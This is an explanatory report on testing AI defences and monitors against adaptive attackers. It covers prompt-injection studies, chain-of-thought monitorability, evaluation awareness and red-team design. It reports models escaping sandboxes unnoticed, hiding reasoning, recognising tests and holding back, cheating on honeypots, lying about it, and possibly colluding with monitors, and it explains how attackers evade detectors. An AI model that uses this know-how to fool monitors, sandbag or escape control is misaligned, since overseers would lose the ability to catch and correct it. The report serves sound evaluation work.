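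Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the 78.6% is a share of scenarios, it is consistent with 11 of 14, and Anthropic's later tests used 14 scenarios. The exact 95% confidence interval for 11 of 14 would be 49% to 95%, which is too wide to justify reporting the rate to a tenth of a percent.

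Teams also need to define what counts as an attempt. In the public competition, participants could try an attack, watch the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes among 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

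They also reported that 464 people took part over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes, and that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. These details help in interpreting the rates, because a similar-sized team with less skill might have found far fewer weaknesses in the same number of attempts.

A count of attempts can leave out work done before the test. The tool that attacked Claude Opus 5 in the coding tests had already trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, so the figure of 200 attempts per scenario understates the work behind the result. A full account of search effort would include that training, along with the team's hours, computing budget, knowledge of the system and feedback during the test.

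## Machine-learning studies in which the attacker adapts

An evasion rate depends on how hard the attackers searched and on whether they looked for weaknesses in the defence under test or reused attacks on an older one. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly designed new attacks for individual published defences, and most of the defences did much worse against them than their developers had reported.

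### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The early studies dealt with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Some defences try to make the classifier label these pictures correctly, while others are detectors that flag them, which is closer to what a monitor does.

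In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an adversary who didn't know a detector was there. Against a fully informed adversary, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the adversary was unaware of it, but a fully informed adversary got every picture past it. An adversary who knew the detection method but had to train their own copy of the detector to practise on still succeeded 98% of the time, though the pictures needed more than twice as much alteration. Keeping the trained detector secret therefore made the attacks more visible to people but hardly less successful.

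Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that their defences withstood fully informed attackers, but offered no mathematical proof. Seven defences blocked the attackers' usual method of searching for the classifier's errors but did not remove the errors, so a better search could still find them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two performed as their developers had claimed. One used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. That classifier still labelled 47% of altered pictures correctly.

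By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test in which the developers tried to adapt their attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen of them and got past all thirteen, at least in part. The table gives the share of altered pictures that some of these defences flagged or labelled correctly:

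| Defence | Re-tested by | Developers' test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing of the picture | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners Take All plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| "The Odds are Odd" detector | Tramèr and colleagues | 71.4% | 0% |
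| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 30% | 11% |

In comparable tests, classifiers that used adversarial training alone correctly classified more than 40% of altered pictures. The three combinations in the table scored lower, so the added defence had weakened the classifier, and the developers' tests did not show this.

### Language models since 2025

Language models face similar threats from prompt injections and from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against these threats. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants to attack the defences, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

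Two defences that reword the model's instructions let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but over 95% of attacks designed to defeat them. Against a model trained to resist known injections, 2% of fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Four of the twelve defences were detectors that screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

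MELON, another of the twelve, relies partly on attackers not knowing a hidden instruction. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

These twelve defences are not a random sample, and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each one. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four re-evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected teams. But CAISI, a separate team, saw a similar jump in attack success when it used new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had looked much more robust than its predecessor against known ones. The new attacks were developed in one simulated workplace and also worked in three others, so an attacker may not need to know the target's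 setting in detail.

Newer models show the same gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes tests of seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker began with a fixed injection and could revise it up to 64 times in all, stopping at the first success. Since 64 tries would beat one even without any learning, the last column of this table gives the most that simply repeating the original attack could be expected to achieve:

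| Agent | Original attack, one try | Adapted, up to 64 tries | Original attack repeated 64 times, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

For GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, repetition can't explain the increase, so revising the attack must have helped. For Sonnet 5, repetition could explain the whole increase. The fixed test was also useless for choosing between agents. Kimi K2 had nearly the lowest attack success rate of the seven before adaptation and the highest after it, while Sonnet 5 went from the middle of the group to the lowest.

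The result of an adaptive test also depends on how strong the attacker is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but an automated adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time, well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The underlying models and tasks differed, but a stronger search probably explains part of the gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptation raised the average attack success rate across several defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. A developer who reports that adaptive attacks succeed 28% of the time has measured one attacker's performance, and a better attacker may succeed much more often.

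### Defences that held up

Some defences have done well by limiting what the system can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations. The attacker tried to extract secrets that the testers had given the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

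The attacks built on one another, so they don't count as 15,000 independent tests. The filter's task was also unusually well defined, because an operator can list the secrets that must not get out, which is impossible for all the harmful actions a coding agent might take.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop untrusted text from authorising any action. All 12 adaptive attempts to authorise one failed. Even if those attempts were independent, the attackers' true success rate could be as high as 22%, so the claim depends much more on the developers' exhaustive check of the rule itself.

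Restrictions can also make an agent less useful. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a defence called CaMeL cut attack success on a new set of cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent scored only 27.5% for useful work. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent scored 90%. The cases were fixed rather than designed for each defence, so adaptive attackers might do better against both.

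Learned detectors have some good results too. *WARD* (2026) reports that a guard model of the same name kept near-perfect detection under attacks aimed at it. The attacker had up to ten tries per case, twice as many as in training. One test used the attack tool WARD was trained against, but another used a separate tool. Several defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had looked just as good in their developers' tests, so an outside team should try to break WARD before anyone relies on it.

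### Why developers' own tests were too favourable

Some developers tested their detectors against attacks that were too weak. One of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner evaluated caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods. Against a stronger method, still not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% of attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of normal pictures.

Other developers reused attacks that had worked on an earlier defence and called them adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues found this was common, even when the new defence worked differently and the attack needed changing. They also found mistakes in the developers' attack code. Such mistakes are easy to miss because they make the defence look better, which is what the developer hopes for.

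A further problem with fixed test sets is that developers can train on them and they become too easy for newer models. On the older cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those cases could not have shown whether a new defence helped.

Developers also stopped searching for attacks too early. The team behind the random-resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Testing need not have taken the developers long. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them.

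A developer has little to gain from breaking a defence just before publishing it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply from the developers of one broken defence, who had considered attacks designed specifically against it to be outside their paper's scope. People who re-test defences have the opposite incentive, since a broken defence makes a better paper than one that held. That incentive matters less because others can easily check a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

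### Rules for an adaptive test

The re-evaluation papers recommend much the same rules, which Carlini and colleagues set out most fully:

- **State the threat model.** This means the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without it, a developer can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. The attacker should know everything about the defence except a replaceable secret, like a cipher's key, that querying the system can't reveal.
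- **Design the attack after finishing the defence.** If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to start again with an attacker who knows about the change.
- **Check that the attack works.** It should succeed against the same system without the defence, and against older defences that others have already broken.
- **Vary the effort.** An attacker with 200 tries can always stop after 100, so a larger budget can't make the best attack worse. If measured success falls by more than chance would explain, the attack is faulty. The search should continue until doubling the effort no longer helps.
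- **Count the best attack on each item.** If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test items, both average 50%, but an attacker who can use either succeeds on all of them.
- **Report performance on harmless cases.** Carlini and Wagner suggest giving a detector's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating such rules as a checklist, since a useless defence could satisfy every one. Nasr and colleagues add that developers should make it easy for people to attack the defence by hand. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated search can learn to fool the program that scores it.

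Some recent papers are careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method of training models to resist injections and tests it with an adaptive attack tool, which made no progress in most configurations. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the tool never received a signal it could learn from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers who knew the defence they faced, and identifies the one defence it lacked the budget to test this way.

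A test that uses a strong adaptive attack can still contain a measurement error. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), testers used the same attack each time but changed what text the guardrail could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none.

Results also go out of date quickly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attack success fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next minor release. Fable 5 scored better partly because it refused more requests altogether, which is different from resisting attacks.

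### The objection that real attackers have limits

Real attackers have limited time, money and access, and each failed attempt may expose them. A defence that takes a week to break could therefore still be useful. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set these practical limits aside and gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, and argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

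Their argument holds for computing time, which is cheap and invisible to the defender. It is weaker for attempts against a live system, because an operator can log them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. If those rates carried over to real use, an operator who reliably cut attackers off after 150 queries would reduce their success rate from 34% to 13%.

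Many studies leave out the benefit a defence could get from noticing repeated attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the attacker remembers up to 15 rounds, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the last. This is realistic for a service that can't link one session to the next. An operator who can link sessions should run the test with and without giving the defending model memory of earlier sessions, to measure how much linking helps.

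How well the risk of exposure protects a system depends largely on whether the attacker can practise elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner's adversary trained its own copy of the detector and succeeded 98% of the time without practising on the real one. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested as stand-alone filters were not proprietary, so an attacker could practise on them privately. An operator with a private detector is better protected, unless attacks on similar detectors also work on it.

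A defence that is safe only because breaking it takes weeks of expert work may not stay safe for long. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI research agent improved on the best existing attack methods, mostly by recombining them, and the paper proposes testing every new defence against such agents, at a minimum.

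Nasr and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers. A developer who makes the stronger claim that a defence is too hard to break should measure how many live attempts an attacker needs before the first success and what share of the failed attempts the operator noticed. In the tests reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, which leaves an operator little time to notice an attack.

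### When the agent itself may be the adversary

In the prompt injection studies, an outsider attacks the AI agent, whereas a monitor may have to catch an agent that is pursuing harmful aims of its own. Such an agent can act without being prompted by a suspicious message. The detectors in these studies mostly scan incoming text for signs of an attack, while a monitor examines what the agent does.

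The success rates could be too high to apply to an agent that forgets each session and never learns which actions the monitor flagged. The automated attackers made many attempts and received feedback on each, and some could see the detector's confidence score. An agent without memory or feedback has far less information, and it may not be able to search for a successful attack at all before it acts.

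They could also be too low. An outsider has to attack through an email or a web page, while the agent already has access to the files and commands it needs. The agent can do honest work for months while it waits for a good opportunity to attack, so there may be no failed attempts for the operator to notice.

The studies also depended on attackers who were trying to win. The human competitors competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the automated attackers pursued the goal the researchers set. If developers use a model whose aims are in doubt to attack its own monitor, a low success rate might mean that the monitor is good or that the model held back. The researchers also knew the attacker's goal and could check whether the attacker had achieved it. When an agent's aims are unknown, testers can score only the kinds of harm they thought to look for.

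## Tests of AI monitors and how they differ from checkpoint tests

Developers typically have one AI agent review the actions of another, and since late 2025 they and outside evaluators have published tests of how well this works. In most of these tests the agent under review plays the adversary, which makes them more relevant to AI control than the prompt injection studies. Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release.

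### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts), or both. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That advantage lasts only while models write their reasoning down and don't shape it for its readers.

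Models are getting better at working without written reasoning and at controlling what they write. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. The technical paper behind the December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), draws on tests of the models themselves. It concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

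The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

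AISI told models to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, left unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Counting every run, it left unnoticed in about 16%.

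The higher figure is the right one for judging the monitor, because there is nothing to catch when the model refuses. The lower figure is closer to how often this model would get out if told to. Neither is an estimate of how often a model would try without being told. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) traces the same two abilities to stages of a model's training. The paper found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control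 over what it writes. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable, so monitorability can fall without anyone intending it, and Wang and colleagues expect it to keep falling.

The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the evaluation used. Models can also become less open without being trained to conceal anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that models volunteered less about what they were doing after being trained to reason in the style of a persona. Side tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

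These results go out of date within months. In March 2026 OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had "substantially higher" control over its chain of thought than two earlier models. The same monitor may therefore do worse in autumn than it did in spring because the agent it watches has changed.

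### What developers publish about their monitors

The most useful survey of developers' figures is by Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They argue that monitoring a chain of thought works only if five conditions hold:

1. The model needs to write its reasoning down.
2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the answer.
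4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the reasoning helps more than watching actions alone.

They proposed one measure that developers could publish for each condition, and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Each of the five measures had been published by at least one developer, but no developer had published all of them.

For the fourth condition, the three companies use different sets of tests, so a reader can't rank their monitors. OpenAI reports its monitors' average performance without an adversary and gives separate scores for adversarial conditions. Anthropic reports results on several sets of adversarial cases and on two sabotage tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena. Google DeepMind also uses LinuxArena, along with a version built on its own code and a set of honeypots, which are situations planted to tempt a model into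 misbehaving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has an independent benchmark.

The monitor in the test may also differ from the one in daily use. Davies and Bearman want developers to state any important differences, and they mention that METR's red-team exercises have found gaps in monitoring coverage. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running. A better detection rate would not have helped OpenAI, just as it would not have helped the veterans' hospitals that had no metal detectors.

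A monitor that is running can flag an agent quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another OpenAI incident in which the monitor did so within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. A detection rate would include this case as a success but would not measure the delay.

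### How the choice of attacks changes a miss rate

In November 2026, AISI researchers published a case study of a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The monitor reviewed the actions and reasoning of an agent that had a harmful side task alongside routine computing work. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of attacks prepared in the standard way and up to 23% of those prepared with more effort.

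The AISI paper *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) explains that the researchers searched for several weeks before finding any of the harder attacks. A team whose budget ran out in the second week would have reported that the monitor was nearly perfect and had no reason to doubt it.

The paper argues that this makes it hard for a developer to justify a claim about the monitor, whatever the results. If different attackers produce very different miss rates, the developer must explain why the worst results don't count in order to call the monitor good. If they all produce low miss rates, the developer must argue that no stronger attacker would have done better. Developers' system cards often include a miss rate from at least one kind of simulated attack, but AISI's researchers say the arguments needed to turn such a rate into a claim about the monitor are currently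 missing.

The study covered one monitor and one agent, so the size of the increase may differ for others. But 23% is not a maximum even for this monitor, because the researchers tuned their attacks only on substitutes for it.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A stronger attacker doesn't help if it recognises the test and holds back. Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which a model's chain of thought raises the possibility of a test. ifeng reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

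The company Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some American models, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

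A count of such remarks can be too low, because a model that can reason without writing may recognise a test without mentioning it. The count can also overstate the importance of awareness, because a model may write that it could be in a test, decide that the situation is real and carry on as usual.

The 96% also covers tests only. Recognising a test is a detection problem, so the false alarm rate matters as well as the detection rate. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary sessions, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real work. If it suspected a test in only 10% of ordinary sessions, a model with harmful aims could hold back whenever it was suspicious and miss only a tenth of its real opportunities to cause harm, while avoiding detection in nearly every test.

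A second method is to tell the model about the test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment using a honeypot that tempts a model to cheat on a task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

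The third method compares tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six behaved well less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. If awareness of being tested simply made models behave better, they would have behaved well more often in the tests.

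Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models guessing, often wrongly, what a test is for. For example, an agent that believes the test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong aim. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct aim and telling it a wrong one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

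This may also explain peralice's result. The added line revealed that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the aim. The two studies used different companies' models, so this way of reconciling their results is only a guess. If it is right, evaluators should record both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

### What recognition does to a monitor's score

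In tests of AI monitors, the adversarial agent recognises the test, whereas in airport tests the screeners did. How this affects the monitor's score depends on what the agent does next and how the testers count it.

Suppose a team runs 1,000 attacks against a monitor that would catch 60% of sincere ones, and the agent recognises 80% of the runs as tests:

| What the agent does in runs it recognises | How testers count those runs | Reported detection rate |
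|---|---|---|
| Attacks as usual | Like any other | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Does nothing harmful | Leave them out | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Does nothing harmful | As successes | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| Attacks carelessly and always gets caught | Like any other | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |

In the second row, the estimate is still right, but it comes from a fifth as many attacks, so the uncertainty is more than twice as large. The third row is a scoring mistake that testers can avoid by counting only real attempts, as AISI did when it left out refusals. The last row is the most troublesome because the 92% matches what the formula for recognised airport tests would give, and the records look like those of a good monitor catching a determined adversary.

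The monitor can also recognise a test, since it is a model too. Simulated attacks sometimes leave traces in the record, such as a stray reference to the assigned task, which can make them easier to catch than real ones. These traces are the closest counterpart to the bag that airport officials used for every test. Other artificial features can make a simulated attack look less serious than a real one, so a test can either overstate or understate how well the monitor catches real attacks.

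An agent's knowledge of the monitor can also affect a test. According to ifeng, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them they were being monitored. If testers mention the monitor and ordinary users don't, the monitor has less reasoning to read in the test than in ordinary use, so the test may underestimate how well it works.

### Remedies

Testers have tried to make their tests harder to recognise. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), test environments need realistic data and responses from the agent's tools, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. Airports could hide a tester by sending someone the screeners didn't know, whereas people testing AI have to make every file, date and error message convincing. Each new model may also notice something the last one missed.

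Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In a test of hacking ability, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

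Another remedy is to rely less on staged tests. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's team has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. As in TSA's comparison of local and headquarters testers, a wide gap shows that something is wrong with the test even when nobody knows the true rate. The comparison works best for common decisions, such as whether to respect a warning, because deliberate sabotage may be too rare in real use to compare.

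Peralice's experiment suggests an easier check, which is to run part of any test with and without a line telling the model it is being tested. A large difference in scores means that the score depends on whether the model recognises the test. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

The check matters when buyers or regulators compare models. On a set of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, although the honeypots alone would have made Fable 5.2 look much more honest.

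### What companies and evaluators withhold

Readers of a published evaluation often can't see the evidence behind it. The clearest recent example is a different kind of evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

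Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached different conclusions.

The agreement limited how far redaction could mislead. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Redactions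 can also be small. For METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version.

This is roughly the reverse of the 2025 airport audit, because an AI company already holds the evidence about its own systems. Customers, other researchers and the public do not have access to it.

Published tests of monitors have the same kinds of gaps. In its December report, AISI identifies the newest model only by the code name DERWENT and does not disclose who made it. Davies and Bearman add that developers' figures come mostly from private tests and private configurations, which outsiders can't repeat. It is reasonable to withhold a monitor's weaknesses to protect it, but protection is a poor reason to withhold the number of attacks in a test or how testers counted refusals.

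### Where the comparison with checkpoints breaks down

TSA's national team ran four tests on the trip that GAO observed, while a developer can run thousands of simulated attacks without anyone travelling. A developer can also run the same attacks against an old monitor and a new one, a comparison that would have settled whether airport screening declined after 1978. But being able to repeat tests so easily also makes it easy to keep adjusting a monitor to the same attacks, which inflates the measured detection rate. Digital tests can also harm people outside the test, as AISI's incident showed.

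**Shared weaknesses.** Suppose that every screener misses 5% of items, independently of the others. Someone who carries the same item through ten checkpoints has a 40% chance of getting it through at least once and practically no chance of succeeding all ten times. Suppose instead that every copy of a monitor always misses the same 5% of attack types and always catches the rest. An attacker who picks one type at random and repeats it ten times has a 5% chance of succeeding every time and a 95% chance of never succeeding. Both systems have a 95% detection rate, but for the monitor that figure greatly overstates the protection against anyone who has found a type that works. However, the developer can fix every copy with one repair, whereas an airport agency has to retrain its screeners one by one.

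A person planning to get past a checkpoint has to find out how it works, but a model may already have learned about its monitor from its training data, since developers publish descriptions of their monitors and researchers publish tests of them. The model that plays the adversary in a test may not have been trained on the same material. If it is an older model, trained before a description came out, it is less informed than the adversary the monitor will face. The monitor may also have been trained on published attacks and catch them more easily than new ones. Both problems make the measured detection rate too high, though it is unclear by how much.

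**The strength of the stand-in.** Airport testers with inside knowledge were probably more capable than most attackers, but in AI tests the stand-in is often less capable than the attacker it represents. The agent in AISI's case study was much weaker than its monitor, while agents in real use are usually at least as capable as their monitors. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes an experiment in which detection depended on the relative strength of agent and monitor. A weak stand-in makes a monitor look better than it is, and a strong one that holds back can do the same.

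A developer may use one model as both agent and monitor. The two copies may then have the same blind spots, and Davies and Bearman list collusion between monitor and agent as a further risk. If testers replace the agent with another company's model, they will miss both problems and probably overestimate detection. Instructing the same model to attack can reveal the blind spots, but it reveals little about collusion, which might appear only when the agent has harmful aims of its own. Covert airport tests similarly don't show what a screener would do for an accomplice. If a model finds its own style of reasoning easier to follow, that could partly offset this overestimate, and a developer can check by trying several pairs of models on the same attacks.

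A fake gun is a reasonable item for testing a checkpoint because people know what real guns look like on an X-ray. Nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases in which a capable model deliberately tried to get harmful work past its monitor. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked, but cheating on a task may look quite different from attacking a monitor.

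Known real incidents are a biased sample. Rein notes that the recent ones left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning, which made them much easier to notice. An incident that left little evidence might never have been noticed, so a detection rate based on known incidents would be too high. Simulated attacks may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, and testers can't correct for the difference until they have confirmed attacks to compare them with.

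## Designing a red-team exercise for an AI monitor

Banks and nuclear plants also have to test their defenses without the real attackers. Their regulators have spent years working out who should play the attacker, who may know about the test and who decides the result. A developer testing an AI monitor can use some of their answers and avoid some of their mistakes.

### Test attacks on European banks

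TIBER-EU is a European framework for tests in which hired hackers attack a bank's live computer systems with its consent. The Dutch central bank began the first version in 2016, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common EU version in 2018. Large EU banks must now take such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

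The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) separates the roles in a red-team test of a bank. A small control team inside the bank plans the test and manages its risks, but the bank's defenders don't know it is happening. An outside firm researches who might attack the bank and how, and a red team turns that research into attacks. A test manager from the public authority follows the work and can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules.

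Separate teams do the research and carry out the attacks because a red team that chose its own scenarios might favour methods it already knew (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019, *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*).

The red team has at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets. Real attackers may take longer and ignore the law, so the control team can give a stalled red team a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. Otherwise, the red team could spend the whole test on a bank's strong outer defences, and the bank would never learn whether it can detect an intruder already inside. The test manager must approve each leg-up, and the red team must record it, since a reader might otherwise think the testers had got in unaided.

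Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the test together step by step. The bank then writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names the staff responsible for fixing it. Nobody passes or fails, and the authority certifies only that the test followed the rules.

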